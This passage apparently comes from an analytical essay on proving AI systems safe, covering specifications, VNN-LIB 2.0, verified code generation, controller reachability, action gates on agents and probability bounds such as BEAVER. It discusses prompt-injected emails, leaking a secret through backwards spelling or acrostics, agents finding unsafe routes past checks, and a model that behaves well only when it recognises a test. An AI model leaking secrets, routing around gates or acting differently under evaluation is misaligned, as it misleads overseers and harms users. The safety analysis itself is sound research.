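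Such a machine would be worth having, because it would stop people from ordering smallpox if smallpox were on its list. But in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, an AI designs a new virus, which may not be on any list. A machine that made only sequences from an approved list would block the new virus, but also every new vaccine. Allowing the vaccines while blocking the virus would require the biological knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA screening among their worked examples and ask for proof that the risk stays below a "conservatively specified bound". They name the relationship between molecular structure and disease as the world model, but the example doesn't explain how to obtain it.

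### Narrow statements about a language model

People who want to prove facts about language models can also replace "safe" with a narrower property. Such a partial specification rules out one particular failure without defining "honest" or "harmless".

Suppose an assistant reads a user's email and can call a payment tool. The software around it adds a line to every prompt that says whether the user has approved a payment. A developer might want to prove that the payment call never follows a prompt marked "not approved". A simple pattern describes the set $R$ of such prompts, and the call has a fixed format, so a program can recognise both. Because sampling gives every response some probability, the statement has to be a limit:

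$$\Pr\big[\text{response to } p \text{ contains the payment call}\big] \le 10^{-9} \quad \text{for every } p \in R.$$

The oracle could immediately decide whether this statement is true. But the developer is probably most afraid of an email with hidden instructions that trick the assistant, and no pattern identifies trickery. The statement also doesn't cover an attacker who fools the user into approving a payment, or a model that moves the money by filling in a form on the bank's website. A more awkward problem for anyone hoping to certify the weights is that a few lines of ordinary code could block the payment tool unless the approval is there. That guard would give a stronger guarantee than the theorem, since it allows no unapproved calls at all, and nobody would have to look inside the model.

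A second example is a secret string, such as a password in the hidden instructions that a company places before the user's message. The obvious specification, that the response never contains the password, is both too strict and too weak. It forbids the model from repeating a password that the user has typed, even though the user learns nothing from the answer. A model could also spell the password backwards, or hide it in the first letters of a poem, without breaking the rule. The specification could forbid these encodings, but an attacker can always invent another.

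A better specification compares two runs. Let $\mu_{s,p}$ be the model's distribution over responses when the secret is $s$ and the user's message is $p$. Require that

$$\mu_{s,p} = \mu_{s',p}$$

for any two secrets and every message that contains neither. If changing the secret never changes the distribution, then no response can reveal anything about it in any encoding. Security researchers call this property non-interference. It says nothing about the meaning of any sentence, yet it rules out every leak of this kind. It has costs, though. A model that satisfies it can't use the password for anything unless the user types it first. Exact equality would also almost certainly fail in a real network, where any change to the input shifts the probabilities a little. A workable version has to tolerate a small difference, and an attacker who asks thousands of questions may be able to exploit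 it.

### Comparing two networks

Until recently, the field's common specification language could not express a comparison like this directly. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the language used in the annual competition, assumed a single network with one input and one output, so engineers who wanted to compare networks had to merge them into one file first. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the merged file is not the one engineers deploy, and that merging keeps a verifier from reusing results about one copy when it analyzes the other.

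Their new version lets a query declare several networks. It can mark one as equal to another, meaning the same file used twice, or as isomorphic to it, meaning the same structure with different weights. With two copies of one network, an engineer can ask whether raising one input ever lowers the output, such as whether more debt ever lowers a borrower's risk score. She can also ask whether every pair of nearby inputs gets similar outputs, whereas older robustness questions covered only the inputs near one chosen photograph.

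Isomorphic networks arise when a company rounds a model's weights to save memory, or retrains it. Call the original $f$ and the compressed copy $g$. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so to prove that the two agree within $\varepsilon$ on a set $X$, the engineer asks for inputs $a$ and $b$ with

$$a = b, \qquad a \in X, \qquad |f(a)_i - g(b)_i| > \varepsilon \ \text{ for some } i.$$

If none exist, the copy agrees with the original on all of $X$.

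Tracking the shared input tightens the bounds here, as it did when a zonotope cancelled $x$ against $-x$. If $f(x) = 3x$ and $g(x) = 3.01x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, separate bounds allow a difference of up to 6.01, but the true difference never exceeds 0.01.

Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version in the new language. But a query in this language can't compare numbers stored in different formats unless its author lets the verifier treat all numbers as exact, which brings back the problem of rounding. Inputs also have a fixed size, so a statement about a 500-token response would probably need 500 linked copies of each model.

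Agreement is still the most promising of these statements for language models, because the original model serves as the specification. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually meet, and that in most cases nobody can define that set precisely. For agreement, $X$ can be every prompt up to a given length. That may be stricter than necessary, since the models might differ only on gibberish, but nobody has to specify what any prompt means.

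Even with an agreement proof, the compressed model inherits every fault of the original, and small differences between the two build up as the model writes. Suppose that, after any text, one model's next-token distribution can be turned into the other's by moving at most a share $\delta$ of the probability. Then $n$-token responses from the two models can be paired so that they match with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 500 tokens, that is 61 per cent. The proof therefore allows a response that the original almost never gives to make up 39 per cent of the compressed model's responses. Lowering that to 0.1 per cent requires a $\delta$ of about two in a million.

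### An objection to every kind of proof

The oracle could read the weights perfectly but still could not establish harmlessness without a specification of it. A verifier that never examines the model's internals has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues designed their framework so that a guarantee could hold even if the AI stays uninterpretable. The verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the provably safe systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Neither proposal depends on certifying a language model's internals, but the objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds apply fully to both. The shortage of specifications therefore counts against any attempt to *prove* that a general-purpose model is safe.

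Work on generated code and controllers avoids much of the problem by choosing narrower subjects, although people also make mistakes when they specify code. Sampling avoids some of it too, because a panel of doctors can judge 1,000 answers one at a time even if they can't define harm, whereas a proof needs the definition in advance.

The argument counts against certifying internals only where a simple guard can enforce the same rule, as with the payment tool. Non-interference is less clear-cut, because a guard could run the model a second time with a dummy password and compare the results, though this doubles the computation. Any approach to the honesty question needs access to the internals. VNN-LIB 2.0 can refer to hidden values, so an engineer can now specify that "the model never asserts what the probe marks as disbelieved", at least for outputs of fixed length. But only experiments on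 the model's internals can show whether the probe reads beliefs.

The clearest case for a proof from the weights is agreement between a model and its compressed copy. A guard checking this agreement would have to run the original alongside the copy, which would lose the savings from compression. Verification researchers could have posed this problem for GPT-2 without deciding what honesty or harm means, but loose bounds stand in the way of a proof.

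## What proofs about code and controllers cover, and what they leave

A sorting function or a cruise control is much easier to specify than a chatbot, so some researchers give full proofs about programs that language models have written, or about small networks that steer machines. Others prove rules about the actions open to an agent, a language model that can use tools. None of this work requires certifying the language model itself.

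### How a checker replaces trust in the model

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the name *vericoding* for generating programs together with proofs that they meet a formal specification. Their experiments follow a simple loop:

1. The language model receives a file that contains the specification, with gaps where the program and its proof should go.
2. The model fills the gaps.
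3. A script searches the new text for tricks that would switch off the checker. In Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the word "sorry" makes the system accept a statement without proof.
4. The checker runs on the completed file. If it rejects the file, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five times in all.

If $c$ is the finished program, an accepted file establishes

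$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, c(x)).$$

This theorem has the same form as the statements about neural networks in the first section, with the program in place of the network. The language model's weights don't appear in it, so it is true however the model found the proof.

The user still has to trust the checker. Lean has a small kernel that tests every step against fixed logical rules. Dafny and Verus pass most steps to an automatic solver, which leaves less for the model to prove but gives the user more software to trust. The user also has to trust the compiler. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) warns that a compiler fault can silently turn verified source code into a faulty program.

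Before language models, the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proofs run to about 165,000 lines. Adding one feature took roughly a person-year of proof repairs. Donaldson gave up most of his work on formal methods in favour of random testing because such projects would not scale. He now thinks the language models of late 2025 crossed a threshold, since proofs are hard for people to write but easy for a machine to check.

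He is less hopeful about fully automatic verification, where a program searches all the states a system can reach. In his words, "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". Neural network verifiers face a similar limit, because the loose bounds described earlier come from the network and the method rather than from a shortage of people to write proofs. A language model may still help by inventing better methods.

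### A sorting function that does not sort

The loop can guarantee only what the specification states. Suppose someone asks for a sorting function and requires only that the numbers in the output never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it.

The obvious fixes to the specification still allow other useless programs. The table shows what such a program could return for the list 3, 1, 2 as requirements are added.

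| The output must | A program that passes | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| be in order | returns an empty list | nothing |
| also have the same length as the input | returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| also contain only numbers from the input | repeats the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| also contain each number as often as the input does | has to sort | 1, 2, 3 |

The last requirement makes the output a permutation of the input, so only one output can satisfy both it and the ordering requirement. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its example, a function that sorts every third number in a list and leaves the others alone. Without the condition, a program could overwrite every third number with zero and still pass.

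Even the complete specification only fixes the output. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one would satisfy it, even though a list of 20 numbers has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out running time, memory use and run-time errors. An untrusted model can therefore choose any program the specification allows, including a slow one or one whose running time reveals something about secret data.

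### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on the largest collection of vericoding tasks at the time. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean problems in the collection, the best single model solved 15 per cent, and all nine together solved 25 per cent.

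A year later, in *Maestro*, Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on Verina as ordinary coding agents, and each solved all 189 problems. On AlgoVeri, a harder set of 77 classical algorithms, the agents solved between 69 and 71. Maestro, a system that runs several agents at once under a coordinator, raised this to 75 or 76.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable. The 2025 models received the checker's response only between attempts, while the 2026 agents could run Lean as they worked. Some of the problems may also have been in the newer models' training data. But neither difference is likely to explain all of the rise from 15 to 100 per cent.

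Maestro can also disprove statements. With its best model, it proved 589 of 600 proof obligations from real verified projects and gave checked refutations of the other 11. This matters for code because a failed proof may mean that the program is wrong. In one AlgoVeri task, two models wrote the standard push-relabel algorithm, which computes the maximum flow through a network. The program passed every test a separate judge had devised. During the proof, an agent found a graph on which the program broke its specification. Maestro, using one of the models, repaired the program and proved the new version correct.

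Li and colleagues present this as a bug that tests had missed, but the case is less clear because the specification treated a connection listed twice differently from the textbook definition. The proof required the program to match the specification, but it could not establish which of the two treatments users want.

Most of these tasks are also small. Bursuc and colleagues say that theirs typically take fewer than 100 lines of code. *P³* (2026) goes further with a benchmark built from real GitHub libraries. As in AlgoVeri, the model receives the specification and has to write only the program and the proof. Li and colleagues ran Verina the same way, although in its full version the model also has to write the specification.

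### Errors in the specification

The checker cannot catch a wrong specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents to look for such errors in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short Lean problems with specifications written by people. The agents judged 80 of the 161 arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted every one.

Many of the errors were slips in logic. Fifteen specifications confused "if $P$ then $Q$" with "$P$ and $Q$". For example, someone who means "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest number" might write "the list is non-empty *and* the result is its largest number". No program can meet that requirement on an empty list, so attempting a proof will expose the mistake. Weak specifications are more dangerous because the proof succeeds. The three agents that Sosso and colleagues tested proved programs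 correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed specifications.

Bursuc and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale when they inspected random samples of successful solutions. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. A rising success rate on such benchmarks therefore shows that models prove more theorems, some of which may not be useful.

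Yang and colleagues tested whether models could write the specifications as well. They asked six models to specify 164 short functions, then checked whether each specification accepted correct input-output pairs (about 756 per function) and rejected pairs produced by deliberately damaged programs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28 per cent of the functions.

That figure probably understates how well models write specifications. A specification counted as accepting a pair only if a model could prove that it did, and the proofs were often too hard. When Yang and colleagues gave expert-written specifications to the same prover, only 30 per cent passed the tests on correct pairs. The best model's specifications scored about the same as the experts', so a large part of the shortfall must come from the proving.

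Sosso and colleagues obtained a much better result with Claude Opus 4.6. Over three rounds of prompts, it wrote what they count as a valid specification for 159 of CLEVER's 161 problems. The agents themselves made these judgements, though the researchers inspected them. By a stricter measure, Claude proved its specification equivalent to CLEVER's for 65 of the 80 problems whose official specification was sound. Much of the remaining gap came from ambiguity in the English descriptions. When the researchers asked Claude for every reasonable reading of the descriptions for 105 problems, it produced 290 candidates, of which only 15 matched the official version.

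This ambiguity limits the claim that nobody has to trust the model. The claim holds for the program and the proof, but if a model also writes the specification, someone has to check that the formula means what the customer meant, and no proof checker can do that. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to resolve real-world software issues, uses specifications that models generated and other language models helped to audit. Such audits may work well, but they rely on judgement and testing.

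### Controllers and the equations of motion

Engineers usually know what a controller must achieve before they train it. They can describe the state of a car or an aircraft with a few measured quantities, write equations for how these change, and define the region of forbidden states. The remaining task is to prove that the network keeps the machine out of that region.

A Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity described earlier, proves that a system settles at its target. Let $x$ be the distance from the target, and suppose that

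$$\dot x = x + u,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate at which $x$ changes and $u$ is the controller's output. With $u = 0$, any error grows. Now let a small network supply

$$u = -2.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

slightly lopsided, as training might leave it. Take $V = x^2$, which is positive everywhere except at the target. Its rate of change is $2x\dot x$. When $x$ is positive, $\dot x = -1.1x$ and $V$ changes at the rate $-2.2x^2$. When $x$ is negative, $\dot x = -0.9x$ and the rate is $-1.8x^2$. So $V$ falls wherever the system starts, and $x$ must approach zero.

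The proof for the two-neuron network in the first section used the same two cases. On a real machine the state has several dimensions, and a verifier must bound the rate of change of $V$ across a whole region, but the resulting certificate holds for all time.

It holds only for the equations in the proof, though. Here they assume that the controller reacts continuously, while a computer updates its output at intervals. Suppose that it uses the simpler rule $u = -2x$ and holds each value for $T$ seconds. Then after each interval,

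$$x_{\text{new}} = (2 - e^T)\,x_{\text{old}}.$$

With $T = 1$, the error changes sign and shrinks to 72 per cent of its size at each step. With $T = 1.2$, it grows by 32 per cent at each step and the system diverges, although the continuous version is provably stable.

Reachability analysis handles such intervals directly. A tool starts from a set of possible states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach by the next update, and repeats this until the time limit. If none of the sets touches the forbidden region, the system is safe for that period.

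*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of tools for this problem. One benchmark is a cruise control run by a neural network. Two cars start a safe distance apart, and the one in front brakes suddenly. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The network receives new measurements every 0.1 seconds, so the proof has 50 rounds. In each round, the tool bounds the network's output over the current set of states, then uses the equations for both cars to carry the set forward 0.1 seconds.

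Bounds can loosen from round to round, much as they do from layer to layer in a deep network. In the earlier one-dimensional system with $u = -2x$, each 0.1-second round can be approximated by $x + 0.1(x + u)$, which equals $0.9x$, so the interval $[-1, 1]$ shrinks to $[-0.9, 0.9]$. A tool that bounds $x$ and $u$ separately doesn't account for their always having opposite signs, and gets $[-1.3, 1.3]$. After 50 rounds its upper bound is about 500,000, while the true one is about 0.005. Better tools therefore keep track of how the control depends on the state from round to round. CROWN-Reach, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, does this by combining linear bounds on the network with polynomials that describe the motion.

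In 2026, four tools took part, on the same twelve benchmarks as the year before. The networks are tiny. One that steers a simple vehicle has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, or about 3,500 parameters. The range of starting states can be tiny too. This vehicle's initial position varies by only 0.05 in each direction. One tool, immrax, can analyse only continuous control, so on benchmarks where the network updates its control signal at intervals, it certifies a slightly different system.

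Because the VerticalCAS benchmark includes equations of motion, a proof can establish whether two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally, whereas the ACAS Xu properties constrain only advice. Nine networks of about 1,950 parameters each give a new instruction every second. The model includes the pilot, who may choose among a few accelerations. It also assumes that the other aircraft flies level, so a proof does not cover an intruder that starts to climb.

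Controller research still uses the internals of networks. Its tools analyze the weights with the same bound propagation as other neural network verifiers. It does not cover large models or tasks that have no equations to describe them. Sasaki and colleagues say that unsolved problems prevent these methods from being applied to very large networks.

### Rules on an agent's actions

A language model that can issue refunds or delete files has no equation of motion, but a developer can put a gate between the model and its tools. Like the guard on the payment tool described earlier, it blocks any proposed action that breaks a rule. Let $G(M)$ be the sequence of actions that gets through when model $M$ does the proposing, and let $\varphi$ be the rule. A proof about the gate's code can establish that

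$$G(M) \text{ satisfies } \varphi \quad \text{for every } M.$$

The guarantee is strong because it makes no assumption about the model. It still holds if the developer releases a new version or an attacker takes over the model. For the same reason, it gives no information about any particular model, so a buyer cannot use it to tell whether her model is honest or would steal from her.

The proof also covers only what the rule mentions. If the rule is that refunds over £100 need a manager's approval, the gate will allow twenty refunds of £99 to the same customer. If the developer adds a daily limit on refunds, the model might then hand out vouchers, which neither rule covers.

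*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce such rules. It found that checking agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce the rules, but that the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study, a monitor cut a household agent's unsafe actions by 65 per cent. In another, checks blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents handling customers' transactions, but the agents kept finding other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly.

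Writing the rules is again the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only about a quarter to a third of the models' translations from English into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. All these numbers are provisional. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty grade because each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields.

### Whether the internals still matter

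Suppose a bank wants a program that adds up its accounts, and a language model writes one with a proof that it meets a specification an expert has checked. Nobody needs to know how the model found the program, because the proof covers the program itself. A certificate for the model's weights would add little, so the defenders of the field's choice are right about this kind of work.

The proof does not cover what the model does while it works. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the agents had ordinary command-line tools, and the researchers switched off web access so that the agents could not look up proofs. Lean checked the final file but not what the agents did on the command line, so the researchers had to rely on their restrictions to limit the agents' actions there. A coding agent working in a company's systems poses the same problem on a larger scale.

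Donaldson's new project, Keystone, brings code verification about as close to a language model as it can get without examining what the model has learned. He and colleagues in London and Lausanne want to verify the software that runs large models for many users at once. To save time, this software reuses earlier calculations and handles many requests together, and each shortcut might introduce a fault or leak one customer's data to another. The specification is unusually clear, because a transformer's output is a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. They aim to prove that the fast software computes this function.

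Success would be valuable, and it would also connect any later proof about the weights more firmly to the system in use. But Keystone uses the model itself as the specification, so if the weights encode a tendency to deceive, the verified software will reproduce it.

### Hatfield-Dodds on residual tasks and on tools

Zac Hatfield-Dodds has doubts about verifying weights, but he likes the idea of using AI to write verified software. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects only to treating it as a substitute for work on the safety of general models.

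He argues first that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Where explicit software does perform better, he says, people should use it, but they will keep using learned systems for a "residual" of tasks, and somebody has to deal with the risks of those systems.

A defender can answer that this uncovered part is shrinking. An agent in 2026 can write and verify many small programs that were beyond the models of 2025, so developers can replace more learned components with proved code. Some learned components can also stay, such as the network in a cruise control, which a reachability proof covers as it is. Tegmark's plan to extract code from networks, described earlier, would let proved code take over more tasks if it worked beyond toy examples.

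These answers reduce the set of tasks that proofs don't cover, but the most important part of it remains. Making proofs easier to produce helps only with tasks that somebody can specify, and controller proofs cover only small networks whose surroundings obey known equations. Open-ended conversation, research and advice meet neither condition. Writing verified software is also one of the uncovered tasks, because a large language model does the writing. As people rely more on verified code, they therefore also make more use of an uncertified model.

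Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the hope that AI can remain a tool that answers questions and does not act. He says that as soon as someone releases such a tool, someone else will turn it into an agent. This would take only "a trivial for-loop" to ask the tool for the best action, expressed as commands for a robot, and ask again after every step.

Proofs can cover a system that runs in a loop, as every ARCH-COMP benchmark is a network in a loop. Those proofs work because equations describe how the network's surroundings respond to each action. A loop is also harmless if the tool can return only programs proved to meet specifications that people have approved, because running it a thousand times yields a thousand checked programs. Hatfield-Dodds's example depends on a tool that will answer any question, which describes the most popular language models but not every possible design.

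A defender's best answer is that the maker of a robot or the owner of a payment system can install a verified gate that checks every command, whoever wrote the loop and whichever model is inside it. This meets the objection for dangers that a rule can describe, such as a robot arm moving too fast near a person. It fails when a series of permitted actions leads to a bad result, as happened with the agents in Dantas and colleagues' review. A gate also protects only the machines whose owners install one. If an owner gives a model free control of a robot, no proof about an interface applies, and any assurance has to come from what people know about the model.

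## What is gained and lost by bounding probabilities

People can bound how often a model fails without adding a gate or analysing its layers. These bounds work for full-size language models, which bound propagation can't yet handle, but they are weaker than a proof that a failure never happens.

People often confuse two kinds of bound. Suppose a model should answer "yes" to some question. A tester asks it 100 times and gets "no" five times. She can say with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of "no" lies between 1.6 and 11.3 per cent. This is a statistical bound, and an unlucky sample could make it wrong. She can also run the model once and read its next-token probabilities, which are 0.93 for "yes", 0.05 for "no" and 0.02 spread over everything else. The probability of a wrong answer is then at least 5 per cent and at most 7, which it reaches if every other token also leads to a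 wrong answer. This bound is deterministic, and it has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a sample.

### Three billion clean trials

If a model fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trials all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out every $p$ that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely, which leaves

$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

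Testing 3,000 prompts without a failure supports a bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If people use the model a billion times, this bound allows a million failures. A bound of one in a billion requires about three billion trials without a failure.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion trials. If the developer retrains the model to remove the fault, the count restarts, because the earlier trials tested different weights. Judging three billion responses at a minute each would take one person 5,700 years, so in practice a program does it. If that program misses half of all failures, three billion trials with no detected failure support a bound of only two in a billion.

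The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 50 requests, each reworded 60 times, and the model's failures depend on the request rather than its wording. The tester then has 50 independent trials, and her bound is about 6 per cent.

### Prompts the sample did not represent

Even a correct bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose a model fails on every question about one rare drug and on no others, and these questions make up 0.05 per cent of the test distribution. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 22 per cent chance of finding no failures, and the resulting bound of 0.1 per cent would be true. But if a hospital uses the model and a fifth of its questions are about that drug, the failure rate there is 20 per cent. In general, if no prompt becomes more than $c$ times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most $c$ times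 the old bound. Here $c$ is 400, so the bound rises from 0.1 per cent to 40 per cent.

An attacker can make $c$ as large as she likes, because once she has found a prompt that works, she can send it every time. Random sampling is also a poor guide to how quickly she will find one. Some failures are hard to find even with a directed search. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team in which some properties have deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attack methods tend to miss. It is designed to expose verifiers that wrongly report such properties as verified. The tasks are artificial, but they show why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no counterexample exists.

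Statistics cannot correct for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. A language model could do something similar if test prompts look different from ordinary ones, perhaps because they are tidier. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 per cent of real requests but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99.9 per cent of test prompts. There is then a 97 per cent chance that a test of 3,000 prompts finds no misbehaviour. The tester would report an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, when the rate in use is 1 per cent.

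Sampling real requests would help, but the developer would then learn about failures only after users had run into them. A certificate covering every prompt in a large set wouldn't have this weakness, because it would hold whether or not a prompt looks like a test. That guarantee is probably the most important thing lost in moving from proofs over sets of inputs to failure rates.

### How BEAVER adds up probabilities

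A deterministic bound avoids part of the problem because even unlikely responses are visible in a model's probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues first published BEAVER, their method for computing such bounds, in December 2025 and have since revised it. They want a guarantee about the model itself because anyone can run it without a guard once a company releases the weights. They say sound verification of language models is commonly considered infeasible because the models are so large. They add that existing verifiers are designed for networks that give one fixed answer, not a distribution over answers.

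BEAVER takes one prompt and a program that decides whether a finished response is acceptable. It keeps a tree of possible responses, starting from the empty one, and repeatedly picks the most probable sequence it hasn't dealt with. If the sequence is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token, and adds the extended sequences to the tree. If the sequence is a complete response, the checking program accepts or rejects it. At every stage, the probability $P$ of an acceptable response satisfies

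$$\text{total accepted so far} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \text{total rejected so far}.$$

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that must write a command to list all the files in a directory, including hidden ones. The checker rejects any response that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the path of the system's password file. On its first run, the model gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15 and `rm` 0.12, and spreads the rest over three other options. BEAVER extends `ls` first, then its most likely continuation, and so on. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has checked four complete responses.

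| Complete response | Probability | Verdict | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | accepted | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | accepted | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | accepted | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | rejected | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The checker accepts plain `ls`, although it doesn't list hidden files, because the specification covers only dangerous commands.

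BEAVER stops here because its *tolerance* was set to 0.08 and no unresolved sequence is more probable than that. The tolerance applies to each unresolved sequence separately, so their total probability can be higher. Here it is 0.33, the gap between the two bounds. No sequence beginning with `rm` or `chmod` can be acceptable, so a method that rejected those beginnings immediately would have lowered the upper bound to 0.83 with three fewer runs. BEAVER does this when the checker allows it.

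The method needs no analysis of the model's layers because it never pushes a set of inputs through them. Each run is an ordinary calculation on one known sequence, so no bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. In one experiment, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, needed about 511 runs per prompt, and a Qwen model with 4 billion needed 560. Each run takes more computation on the larger model, but it didn't need more runs. BEAVER does need the model's next-token probabilities as well as its text, so Wadhwa and colleagues limit it to open-weight models and to developers checking their own. An outside auditor with ordinary access to a closed model couldn't repeat the calculation.

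### Measured bounds on five models

The experiments covered five open-weight models and three kinds of unwanted output. In the privacy task, the model saw five names with email addresses and had to supply the address for a sixth name. A response failed if it contained any of 3,294 addresses from the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. In the coding task, pattern-matching rules checked for insecure C and C++ code. In the toxicity task, a classifier scored the model's continuations of provocative sentences. Each task had 300 prompts, with added instructions urging the model to misbehave.

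The first two columns of results give the average bounds on the probability of an unwanted response. The last column gives the number of risky and safe prompts. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proved that this probability is more than 10 per cent, and safe if BEAVER proved that it is at most 10 per cent.

| Model | Enron address | Toxic text | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
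| Qwen3, 4B | 48–49% | 9–32% | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 46–47% | 68–97% | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 49–53% | 61–100% | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 51–53% | 21–43% | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 48–49% | 76–98% | 155 / 25 / 120 |

These are real bounds on complete language models. They are tight for email addresses, where the model usually puts most of its probability on a few short answers, and loose for toxic text, which can take thousands of forms. Even the tight bounds depend on the checker, and the privacy check doesn't distinguish an address the model memorised from one it guessed from the five examples.

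Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a "sampling verifier" with the same computing budget. This comparison makes BEAVER look better than it should. The sampling verifier draws random responses but adds up their exact probabilities, as BEAVER does, so it makes slow progress when toxic responses come in many wordings. An ordinary statistical test would do much better. For example, one could draw ten responses and classify the prompt as risky if at least four are toxic. If the true probability of a toxic response is 10 per cent or less, this gives a false alarm at most 1.3 per cent of the time. If it is 76 per cent, the lower end of Llama's average, the test correctly identifies the prompt as risky 99.7 per cent of the time. Ten responses of at most 32 tokens take no more than 320 runs of the model, compared with BEAVER's 511, so on such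 prompts BEAVER provides certainty but doesn't save computation.

Statistical sampling is far better than BEAVER at showing that failures are rare. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance for the smallest model on the coding task from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001, the average gap fell from 0.39 to 0.25 to 0.15. Each step took about five times as many runs, reaching roughly 6,100 per prompt. Even if BEAVER has found no insecure code, a gap of 0.15 means it can't show that the probability of such code is below 15 per cent. If the trend continued, which is far from certain, reducing the gap to 0.001 would take more than 100 billion runs for a single prompt. A tester could instead draw 3,000 responses in at most 96,000 runs and, if all were secure, report a bound of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

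Refusals show why proving safety is hard for this method. In another experiment, a reasoning model (one that writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer) produced 301 chains that ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER could certify the answer as safe for only one of them. A model can word a refusal in many ways, and most of the wordings had probabilities below the tolerance. Longer responses make certification harder. The experiments capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows explosively with length.

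Combining BEAVER with statistics extends its results beyond individual prompts. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 279 of Llama's 300 sampled prompts as risky, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that at least 89.5 per cent of the prompts in the distribution are risky. The distribution contains only 5,000 prompts, built from 50 sentence openings, and at the reported average of 4.2 seconds each, BEAVER could check them all in about six hours. That would remove the sampling error, but it wouldn't extend the result to other openings or to an attacker who invents a new kind of instruction.

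### Probabilistic answers from verification tools

The same trade is available inside the established verifiers. NNV, the Vanderbilt tool that works with star sets, also offers conformal prediction, a way of turning samples into a guarantee without any assumptions about the network. In its simplest form, the user runs the network on $n$ random inputs and gives each result a score, such as how close the output came to breaking the specification. She sorts the scores from best to worst. A new input from the same source then scores no worse than the $k$-th of them with probability at least

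$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With 999 inputs, the 990th score bounds the score of a new input with probability at least 99 per cent. But the remaining 1 per cent of cases may include the counterexample that an ordinary verifier would look for.

NNV's developers acknowledge in their entry for the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues reprint, that this mode scales better to large networks but that "only probabilistic guarantees can be provided". Kaulen and colleagues printed the same statement a year earlier. NNV's successor, n2v, also offers conformal prediction.

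SobolBox goes further by reporting properties as "proved" without a proof. It treats the network as a black box, tests it on points spread evenly over the input region, and then searches near the points with the most extreme outputs for worse ones. If the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, it usually reports the property as proved. Unlike bound propagation, whose range may be too wide but never too narrow, SobolBox can miss a violation just outside its range, so its developer, Sarthak Das, calls such answers unsound.

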